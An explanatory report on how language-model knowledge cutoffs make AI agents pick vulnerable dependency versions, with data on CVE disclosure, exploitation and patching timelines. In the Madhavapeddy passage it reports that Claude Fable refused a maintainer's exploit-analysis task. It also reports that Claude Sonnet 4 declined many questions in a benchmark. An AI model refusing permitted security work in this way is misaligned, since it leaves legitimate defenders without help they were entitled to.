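# Out-of-date model knowledge in AI agents' security decisions

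## Knowledge cutoffs and the security decisions agents make

A language model learns from text that ends on some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Agents are language models that use tools to take actions such as editing files, installing packages and proposing changes to a codebase. Companies use agents for months or years after their models' cutoffs, and some of the agents' decisions depend on facts that change from week to week, above all which software versions have known security flaws.

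Suppose that in March 2026 a developer asks an agent to add the packages for React Server Components, a way of building parts of a web page on the server, to a project. The agent runs on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has just released and whose knowledge cutoff is August 2025. The agent chooses version 19.1.0, which came out in March 2025 and was still considered safe in August. But on 3 December 2025 the React team announced that several versions, including 19.1.0, let anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in, and released 19.1.2 as a fix. The old version still installs and the page still loads, and the model could not have learned about the flaw in training because the announcement came after its cutoff.

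### Dependencies, advisories and severity

The React package in this case is a dependency, an outside package that a program uses. A project lists its dependencies in a manifest, which in Python is usually a text file called requirements.txt. An entry that names one exact version, such as requests==2.31.0, is a pin. An entry can also give a range, such as requests>=2.31.0, from which the installer picks a version. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a typical application uses dozens or hundreds of packages, many of which nobody on the project chose directly.

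A CVE is a publicly catalogued software vulnerability with its own identifier; the React flaw is CVE-2025-55182. An advisory is the accompanying notice that lists the affected versions of the product and the version that fixes the vulnerability. Most CVEs also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be to carry out. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and scores from 9.0 are Critical; the React flaw scored 10.

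Security teams check lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) to see which flaws have evidence of real attacks, because severity scores don't measure this. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps one list, and the company VulnCheck keeps another. CISA added the React flaw to its list on 5 December 2025, two days after the announcement.

The files of React 19.1.0 contained the flaw all along and did not change between March and December, but the public record did. Whether a version appears safe to install therefore depends on when someone checks, and a model's answer reflects what was public when its training data was collected.

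### How a model comes to have a cutoff

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). When a prediction is off, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights pick up facts as a by-product, because a model can predict text about a software library more easily if its weights reflect something about that library. The weights don't contain a separate record for each package or a date for each fact.

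When an agent writes "requests==", the model generates the version number one token at a time, using probabilities learned from its training text. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the older practice of a developer reading changelogs and advisories before choosing a release. The study is the main measurement of the versions that models write, and it found that the chosen versions trailed even the models' own cutoffs by 9 to 31 months.

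A model's weights stay fixed after training, so they don't include security advisories published later. The model can still get newer facts through its prompt or its tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, lists web search among the tools that model can use. But someone has to enable the tool, and the agent has to use it when it's needed.

A model reaches customers some months after its training data ends, because it also goes through post-training and safety evaluations. Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 underwent "substantial post-training" after pretraining, the stage that turns a model into a usable assistant. On 24 September, Golberg (2026), in *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu*, reported that Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, had confirmed that Gemini 4 was in post-training. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's release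 nineteen days later in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The table below gives dates for eight models. The dates for the first three come from Wang and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) confirms the release month of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives the dates for Claude Fable 5, and its *Models overview* gives the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI gives the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, and Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) covered that model's launch on the day. The release date for GPT-6.2 Astra matches OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but the cutoff is second-hand, from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry in a software directory.

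| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap in months, rounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 (disputed) | 17 February 2026 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | unconfirmed | 13 October 2026 | unknown |
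| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 |

The gaps are mostly shorter for the later models, though eight models are too few to establish a trend. A newer model can also have the same cutoff as the one before it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as the cutoff for a model released on 1 September, and Fable 5.2, released about two months later, has the same cutoff.

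The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and the present keeps growing after release. Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, commits on its *GPT-6 Astra* page to offering that model until at least 8 September 2027. By those dates, both models will be more than sixteen months past their cutoffs. Some customers deliberately stay on an old model because switching can break a working product, and OpenAI offers fixed snapshots for this reason. Sometimes the provider forces the switch. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026, it began automatically routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

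### Stated and effective cutoffs

Sources give different knowledge cutoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wang and colleagues list May 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), an independent compilation, gives August 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff and January 2026 as the training cutoff. The dates differ partly because "cutoff" has more than one definition. Anthropic uses "reliable knowledge cutoff" for the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, and "training data cutoff" for the date at which the data ends. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the compilation gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and a training cutoff of July 2025.

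Training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A vulnerability disclosed three weeks before the cutoff may appear in one advisory and a few news items, while one disclosed two years earlier has had time to spread into tutorials, forum answers and the release notes of other packages.

A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which its answers on a given subject are current. It can be much earlier than the stated cutoff. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card, that model's cutoff is March 2026, but users may find that its knowledge of some domains stops at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. Google DeepMind does not name those domains in the card, so someone running a security agent on this model would have to test whether Python packaging, for example, is one of them.

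### Which decisions depend on current facts

Much security knowledge stays correct for years. Pasting user input directly into a database query is as dangerous now as it was twenty years ago, and a model with an old cutoff can catch it. An old cutoff causes problems only for decisions that depend on recent information, of which there are five main kinds.

Choosing dependency versions is the most common of these decisions. Whenever an agent starts a project or adds or upgrades a dependency, it needs to know which versions currently exist and which of them have advisories against them. The developer may not notice that the agent made a decision. Wang and colleagues make this point about generated code in general, since anyone who accepts the code also accepts the version it uses.

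Agents also help security teams decide which vulnerabilities to fix first when there are several hundred open findings. The right order changes when analysts revise a score or when a flaw is added to a known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list. A model that only has information about a flaw from the week it was disclosed may still describe it as theoretical long after attackers have started using it.

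An agent reviewing code typically fails by letting through a change that keeps an old dependency, because it knows of nothing wrong with that dependency. It can also object to a good version that came out after its cutoff, because the version number looks like a typo.

Recommendations on cryptography and settings (which algorithm to use, how long a key should be, which features to leave on) go out of date more slowly, usually over years. For example, the recommended amount of computation for hashing a stored password has to rise as attackers' hardware gets faster. Outdated advice of this kind is harder to spot because it was correct for a long time and still appears on much of the web.

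Finally, an agent may have to judge the security of its own tools, including the program that carries out the model's commands, plug-ins, and connectors to outside services. All of these have versions and can have security advisories. Developers update this software far more often than they retrain a model, so the training data often contains nothing about the release in which the model is running. If a user asks whether a connector is safe to leave on, the agent's answer may well describe an earlier version.

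### Vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the cutoff

The React flaw is a post-cutoff vulnerability for GPT-5.4. The React team disclosed it more than three months after the model's training data ended, so the model cannot have learned about it in training. Whether a flaw is pre-cutoff or post-cutoff depends on the model. The same flaw is a pre-cutoff vulnerability for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a cutoff in May 2026. That model could have learned about the flaw but may still fail to take it into account.

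Wang and colleagues describe a case that looks the same but has a different cause. A model writes working Python code that uses cryptography, a widely used encryption library, and notes beside the import that the version should be 41.0.3. That version installs without an error but has seven known CVEs. One of them, CVE-2023-49083, lets a malformed certificate file crash the program. The library's maintainers published it together with a fix in November 2023, fourteen months before the earliest cutoff in the table, so the cutoff doesn't explain why a model from 2026 still writes 41.0.3.

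This second kind is the more common one, at least in Python. Wang and colleagues gave ten models a thousand programming tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and checked the versions they named against public records. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the CVEs attached to those versions were public before the cutoff. The disputed date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does little to weaken this result, because a later cutoff than the one Wang and colleagues used would put more of that model's CVEs before it and raise its share. These figures describe fairly new models, though. The post-cutoff share should grow the longer a model stays in use, because researchers keep finding flaws in the versions it names most often.

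A model's weights contain no information about a vulnerability disclosed after its training cutoff, so no wording of the prompt can make the model recall it. The information has to come from a lookup (a query to a structured, current source such as a package registry or vulnerability database) or from a separate check that stops the vulnerable version later. Training a new model on newer data covers flaws disclosed up to the new cutoff, but not those disclosed afterward.

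A model's weights may well contain information about a pre-cutoff vulnerability without that information affecting which version the model chooses. Better training could in principle help, as could a prompt that gets the model to use what it knows. Present evidence suggests that prompting is unlikely to help much. Wang and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they added plain-language safety instructions, but external version constraints substantially reduced exposure.

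A lookup catches both kinds, but the distinction still matters because the agent has to decide when to perform one. An agent might naturally follow the rule of looking up whatever seems newer than its training and trusting its memory for the rest. It would then check a package released last month but accept cryptography 41.0.3, an old version of a familiar library, without checking. If the proportions in Wang and colleagues' test hold elsewhere, this rule would miss most of the vulnerable versions that agents pick.

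## How fast vulnerabilities are disclosed, exploited and patched

The React flaw, known as React2Shell, shows how quickly the facts behind a version choice can change. It went from a private report to CISA's KEV list in six days. Security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta, which created React, on 29 November 2025. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was testing it with hosting companies. On 3 December the team released the fixed versions and announced the flaw under its CVE number. Amazon's security staff saw attacks within hours, and CISA added the flaw to its KEV list on 5 December.

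### From discovery to installed patch

React2Shell went through the same steps as most vulnerabilities, but faster. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, which anyone can read if the project is open source, then release a new version and publish an advisory. A CVE Numbering Authority, one of the several hundred organisations that can assign CVE numbers, publishes a CVE record. Public databases copy the record, and scanning tools compare it with each project's dependencies and alert the developers. Each system stays vulnerable until somebody installs the new version. Knowledge of the flaw reaches language models last, because people have to write about it before a developer can train a model on what they wrote.

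Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (2021), in *Open or Sneaky? Fast or Slow? Light or Heavy?*, used 4,377 security advisories from seven package ecosystems to measure how quickly open-source packages release security fixes and how soon advisories follow. Half of the fixes reached users in a new version within 4 days, but a quarter took 20 days or more. Two databases, Snyk and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), published their advisories a median of 17 days after the release. In the typical case, then, the fixed version was available for more than two weeks before a search of either database would have shown the vulnerability in the old one.

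Some of these delays have since grown. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage, says GitHub used to assign him a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). He releases the fixed versions anyway, with "CVE-PENDING" in the changelog.

Attackers can read a public fix as soon as defenders can. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, reported that his website was receiving percent-encoded traversal sequences about ten minutes after developers shared a security patch in public for discussion. These sequences disguise the characters for "go up one folder" in a web address to try to make the server return private files. Maintainers usually discuss such a patch for several days, and Madhavapeddy considers it reasonable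 to release the fix one or two weeks later.

Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs are watching public code repositories. His evidence is the traffic on one website, and scanners constantly send such requests to public web servers, so the timing could be partly a coincidence. His own experiment is more convincing. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he reports that his agents could find the exploit when he knew only roughly what the bug was about, and that he could have been using it well before the public patch. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy had to switch to DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task.

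jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes two ways maintainers protect users while a fix is on its way. Many projects agree on an embargo, in which the finder and the maintainers keep the flaw secret until the fix is ready. Others put the fix into the public code straight away without mentioning security and count on nobody noticing. In one case jefftk describes, somebody noticed the change, worked out what it was for and posted that publicly, which immediately ended the secrecy.

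Embargoes can also fail to keep bugs secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, describes a bug that several groups using language models reported separately while the original report was still under embargo. An attacker with similar tools could find the same bug and not report it. Bachmeyer therefore recommends refusing embargoes for bugs found with language models and fixing them in public as fast as possible. That would shorten the period of secrecy, but it would also let attackers study the fix before most users have a version to install.

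### How soon attackers exploit a vulnerability

The most widely quoted measure of attackers' speed is the mean time to exploit calculated by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. It is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack, and it is negative if attacks come before patches on average. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018, though SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* assigns that figure to 2018 and 2019 together. The mean was 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and 5 days in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. It reached −1 day in 2024, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025.

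This average includes only vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports 138 of them for 2023. Attackers exploited 97 as zero-days, before a patch existed, and the other 41 only after the patch came out. Organisations published about 28,000 CVEs that year, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which draws on the CVE Program's records. The 138 are about half of one percent of that total.

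A few extreme cases can also change a mean a lot. Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws 10, 5 and 2 days before their patches, and two others 3 and 400 days after. The mean is 77 days after the patch, while the median, the middle value, is 2 days before it.

Mandiant's early data showed a similar pattern. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from the start of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019 and found that attackers had exploited 58% of them before a patch was available. At the other extreme were flaws with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 that nobody had seen attackers use until 2019. Most exploited vulnerabilities in the sample were therefore already zero-days when the mean time to exploit was 63 days. The mean has since fallen to −7 days, but that doesn't show that attackers once waited two months and now strike a week early.

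VulnCheck measures the time from a CVE's publication, because that is when defenders often first hear of a flaw, to the earliest evidence of exploitation. It includes every vulnerability added to its known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list during the period, however old the CVE is. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 28.93% of the KEVs added in 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of CVE publication, falling to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. But the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

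It seems odd that the share of immediate attacks went down while attacks as a whole came sooner. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) explains it:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 KEVs) | First half of 2026 (495 KEVs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
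| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The share exploited within the first month hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median dropped because attackers exploited fewer flaws that were more than a year old and more that were between one and twelve months old. Growth in the number of CVEs may explain part of this shift even if attackers aren't working faster, because it makes recent flaws a larger share of those available to attack.

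A vulnerability exploited on or before the day its CVE is published is not necessarily a zero-day. A patch may have been out for weeks while the CVE number was pending, as with rclone. Sometimes a CVE exists only because the flaw was attacked. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives the same caution about flaws exploited on their publication day, and notes that VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 81 of the vulnerabilities first exploited in 2025.

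*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 days from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to CISA's KEV list. Rapid7 looked at newly disclosed vulnerabilities with CVSS scores of 7 or more, which mostly excludes the old ones that lengthen VulnCheck's median.

| Source | Counting starts | Counting stops | Which vulnerabilities | Result for 2025 |
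| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kutscher | Patch release | First known exploitation | Those Mandiant saw attackers exploit | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Garrity | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | All new entries on VulnCheck's list, of any age | Median of 120 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | Entry on CISA's list | Newly disclosed, CVSS 7 to 10 | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 |

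These results are compatible, and none of them applies to a vulnerability picked at random from the CVE list. A security team that mistakes "−7 days" for the time it has to patch each new CVE would conclude that patching is pointless.

Attackers exploit only a small share of CVEs. The 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 equal 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. That percentage slightly overstates the risk from new flaws, because many of the 495 have CVEs published before 2026. About 200 of the CVEs published in the half-year (0.6%) had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. Garrity found almost the same number in earlier periods, when there were far fewer CVEs.

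KEV lists contain only vulnerabilities whose exploitation somebody detected and reported, so the true share is higher, though it is hard to say by how much. VulnCheck found 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added only 245 to its list, partly because CISA concentrates on flaws that matter to federal agencies. An agent that consults only CISA's list will miss many vulnerabilities that are known to be exploited.

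### How long organisations take to patch

The 2026 edition of the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully after detecting it was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's KEV list, down from 38%. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the security company Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised records covering four editions of the report. The data concerns flaws with evidence of real attacks, so organisations probably take longer to patch ordinary ones.

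Attackers needed only hours to exploit React2Shell, while Verizon's median time to patch is 43 days. Model knowledge is updated more slowly still. GPT-5.4 came out 92 days after the React announcement, seven weeks after an organisation patching at the median speed would have removed the vulnerable version. An agent that chooses the React version from memory can reintroduce the vulnerability.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which gives US federal agencies much shorter deadlines for fixing high-risk vulnerabilities, the strictest being three days, and allows them to put off the rest. One reason CISA gives is that AI may further reduce the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes.

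CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out when that deadline applies. An agency answers four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the vulnerability on CISA's KEV list?
- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or reveal all the information on the system?

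An agency has three days to fix a flaw if at least three of the four answers are yes. If those include the flaw being on the KEV list and giving total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. With fewer yes answers, the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or the next scheduled upgrade. React2Shell on a public web server gets four yes answers. It would have got three on 3 and 4 December 2025, before CISA listed it, so the deadline would have been the same.

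An agency's deadline for fixing a flaw can depend on whether the flaw is on CISA's list. For a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control of a system the public can't reach, the agency has 60 days if the flaw is not on the list and three days if it is. An agent working out the deadline from memory will set it 57 days too late if CISA listed the flaw after the model's cutoff.

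The directive covers civilian agencies in the executive branch. They have until 7 December 2026 to meet its timelines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Few cases fall under the three-day deadline. When CISA tried the scheme at one agency, Tenable reports, about 1% of the vulnerability instances did, and the agency could have deferred more than 60%.

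### The growth in CVE numbers

In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast 43,757 CVEs for the year. By May that was clearly too low, and Gamblin (2026) raised it to 65,632 in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. Epoch AI's count passed the new forecast in September and had reached about 109,000 by 5 December. Gamblin had forecast 5,593 CVEs for November, but there were 17,223.

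Up to April, much of the growth came from record-keeping. GitHub published 785 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, largely because it was assigning CVE numbers to older advisories that lacked them. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, increased its count from 26 to 837. Gamblin estimated that AI had discovered less than 1% of the flaws at that point and predicted that growth would level off once GitHub had cleared its backlog.

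The monthly total kept rising, from 5,649 in April to 7,815 in June, 12,252 in August and 17,001 in October. AI-assisted discovery is the most likely reason. Epoch AI notes that the jump in reports coincided with the 7 April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic gave selected partners the model to secure their own software, and said in late May that it had helped find more than ten thousand bugs of high or critical severity. Gamblin credits Anthropic's models with 22 of the vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148 and 271 of those it fixed in Firefox 150.

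Maintainers describe the same change. Craig-Wood counted about 20 security reports through GitHub in rclone's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of these contained something that needed attention. Microsoft addressed 622 vulnerabilities on its July 2026 patch day, not counting another 427 in the browser engine it shares with Google Chrome. Ullrich (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* that the large number made it difficult to point out the noteworthy ones.

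The number of CVEs that anyone has traced to AI is much smaller. Garrity combined two lists and found 1,061. If all of them dated from the first half of the year, they would be about 3% of that period's CVEs. Garrity could match only 126 of the 23,019 findings that Anthropic reported to published CVEs. Both counts are minimums, since finders don't have to record which tool they used and many of Anthropic's findings were still private. Both also end before the steepest part of the rise. Nobody has yet shown how much of the autumn's volume came from AI, and the evidence for AI's role is the timing of the rise and what maintainers report.

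Attackers don't seem to favour these flaws. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the general rate. But 46% of CVEs in November 2026 had a High or Critical score, up from 41% a year earlier, so a team can't make the volume manageable by ignoring everything below High.

### How many CVEs a model has not seen

A simple formula gives the number of CVEs that appeared after a model's training data ended:

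unseen CVEs = disclosure rate × age of knowledge

VulnCheck's ratios give a first estimate of CVE volume. If 495 KEVs equal 1.4% of the CVEs from the first half of 2026, that half-year had about 35,000 CVEs (495 ÷ 0.014), or about 5,800 a month. Garrity also reports that volume was 45% higher than in the previous half-year, so the second half of 2025 had about 24,000 (35,000 ÷ 1.45), or about 4,000 a month.

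GPT-5.4 has a knowledge cutoff at the end of August 2025, and OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026. At 4,000 new CVEs a month, the four months from September to December added 16,000. At 5,800 a month, the 2.1 months from the start of January to the release added about 12,000. The model was therefore missing roughly 28,000 CVEs at release.

Epoch AI's monthly counts from the official records total 24,211 CVEs for the second half of 2025 and 34,903 for the first half of 2026, very close to what VulnCheck's ratios imply. The total for September to February is 25,680, or about 26,000 with the first four days of March. The estimate for this period is about 7% too high because it spreads each half-year's CVEs evenly, although January and February 2026 had fewer CVEs than the spring months.

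Two other counts are within 2% of Epoch AI's. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites 48,185 for 2025, while Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to 47,801. For July 2026, Poleg counts 9,919 using NVD data, compared with Epoch AI's 9,756.

The same calculation with the monthly counts gives these results for four of the models whose dates are known, rounded to the nearest thousand:

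| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | CVEs published in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | End of August 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 26,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | End of January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 25,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 38,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 74,000 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached customers about six months after their training cutoffs, but nearly three times as many CVEs were disclosed during the newer model's gap. GPT-6 Astra's gap was only four months, yet more CVEs were disclosed in that time than in GPT-5.4's six. Developers have shortened the delay between training and release, but disclosures have risen so much that more CVEs now accumulate during the shorter delay. By the end of November 2026, about 123,000 CVEs had been disclosed since the cutoff of GPT-5.4, so a product still running on it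 used a model trained before all of them.

GitHub's older advisories inflate these totals, because a flaw with a 2026 CVE number can have a public advisory from years earlier, which may have been in the model's training data. The totals also leave out some flaws, because they assume that the model's knowledge is complete up to its stated cutoff. The effective cutoff is often earlier, and each month of difference now adds thousands of CVEs.

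Very few of the missed CVEs matter to any one project. The CVE list covers firewalls, printers, phone chips and WordPress plug-ins as well as the packages that programmers install. GitHub's records, which mostly concern open-source packages, made up 21% of the CVEs in the first four months of 2026. At that share, about 5,500 of the 26,000 CVEs that GPT-5.4 missed would be GitHub's. Gamblin classes a CVE as needing prompt action if it is on CISA's KEV list or if EPSS, a published estimate of the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, is above 10%. Only 0.6% of GitHub's CVEs are likely to meet that test, or about 33 of the 5,500. A project with two hundred dependencies might well use none of the affected packages.

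This figure is rough, and it excludes flaws whose CVE numbers come from the software's own maker. React2Shell, which Meta numbered, is one of these, and it was the only flaw that mattered to the developer in the opening example. The small total doesn't help an agent working from memory, because the agent can't tell whether any of its own packages is among the 33 unless somebody checks each one by name and version.

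### Models released after React2Shell

Of the models covered in the previous section, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out two to three months after the React2Shell announcement, but their training data predates it. A March launch date therefore doesn't mean that a model's training data covers the most serious web vulnerability of the previous December, though a customer might reasonably expect it to.

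Claude Fable 5 is the earliest of those models that could have learned about React2Shell in training, leaving aside Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which sources give conflicting cutoffs. Fable 5's cutoff is January 2026, so its training data would have contained no more than two months of writing about the flaw. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 188 days after the announcement.

A model trained on early writing about React2Shell could recognise the flaw, explain it correctly and still tell a developer to install a version with known flaws. React 19.1.2 fixed React2Shell on 3 December 2025, but on 11 December the React team announced two more vulnerabilities that affected that version. One let attackers make a server hang, and the other could reveal parts of its source code. Much of the writing about React2Shell dates from the eight days in between and recommends 19.1.2.

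### Vulnerabilities that nobody has reported

Even current data can't protect against a zero-day that only the attackers know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 that attackers had exploited as zero-days. All 90 now have patches, but during the first attacks there was no advisory and no safe version to install. The count includes only zero-days that someone eventually detected. CISA's three-day deadline doesn't help either, because the directive does not address flaws without a patch, according to Wiley's alert.

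Current data does help organizations that are attacked after a patch is released. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups of attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025, and three more groups exploited it afterward. Anyone who looked up the flaw and installed the patch promptly was safe from the three later groups, unless one of the earlier groups had already broken in.

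## Why models name old software versions

Wang and colleagues asked ten models to write a version number beside every package they used. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, has more than fifty published versions, but 75% of the answers for it were 2.31.0, which has known vulnerabilities. The models came from eight companies and had listed training cutoffs from April 2024 to January 2026, but those with later cutoffs mostly didn't write later versions. Models probably write the version numbers that appear most often in their training text.

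### How common versions crowd out newer ones

As with vulnerabilities, people keep writing about a software version and copying its number into other projects' manifests long after it comes out. A model's training data may therefore contain both an old version and a recent one, but the old one appears far more often.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 lines that begin "requests==", of which 750 continue with 2.31.0 and 30 with the newest release. A model trained to predict the next token will learn to continue such a line with 2.31.0 about 75% of the time and with the newest release about 3%. This training does not favor a version for being newer.

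Security advisories may do little to change this. An advisory explains in a sentence or two that versions below a certain number have a flaw, usually on a page without code, so a model can learn about the flaw without becoming less likely to write 2.31.0 in a manifest. The advisory also adds another mention of the old number.

Old pins also stay in public code for years. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, collected about 70,000 requirements.txt files from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars. For the three libraries they studied most closely, the pins covered nearly the whole release history, and many pointed to versions several years old. Developers are also slow to change the code around those pins. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated functions in their code, meaning functions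 that a library's maintainers advise against using and may remove. Even a copy of GitHub made today therefore contains a lot of code for old releases, and a model trained on it can learn old version numbers.

### Effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found the same effect with Wikipedia and introduced the term "effective cutoff". They measured how well various models predicted the text of monthly copies of about 5,000 heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was the month whose text it predicted best.

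For RedPajamas, a model with public training data, that month fell in mid-2019, although the data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. They identified two causes. Recent web crawls still contain many old copies of pages, and the programs meant to remove duplicates miss copies with small differences.

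They also compared two variants of Pythia, another open model. The first variant's training data contained three copies of the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, and its effective cutoff was March 2020. The developers removed duplicates from the second variant's training data, which gave older copies from the web more weight and moved the effective cutoff earlier. This comparison is close to a direct test of the frequency explanation, at least for Wikipedia.

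Those models are all several years old, and developers may clean their data better now. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested newer models with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for event dates at which answer quality suddenly dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, quality dropped for events from September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff of July 2024. For xAI's Grok-4, it didn't drop until late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024.

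Claude Sonnet 4's performance dropped twice, first in February 2023 and again in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of later text. The model declined to answer 47% of the questions about the period between the two drops, compared with 29% of those about the period before, so some of the first drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

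Developers sometimes train a model on data with different end dates at different stages. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026.

A model may be unable to recall a text even if it was in the training data. *HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for models that check academic citations. Apart from Anthropic's, Qwen3-235B had the latest training cutoff of any model tested, but it did about as badly on recent papers as models with earlier cutoffs.

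*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's outdated answer with a dated list of everyone who has held a position, to tell whether the answer was already wrong at the model's cutoff. Software versions allow a similar comparison, because package registries record when each version came out and vulnerability databases record when each flaw became public.

### How PinTrace tested version choices

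Wang and colleagues made that comparison with a benchmark called PinTrace. They started from Stack Overflow questions posted between January 2020 and January 2026 whose accepted answers contained valid Python code. The code had to use at least one library with an entry in OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages. This left 405,707 questions. They chose 1,000 of these as tasks and spread them over 267 libraries, because a random sample would have consisted largely of questions about a few popular ones. Even so, the data-analysis library pandas appears in 142 tasks.

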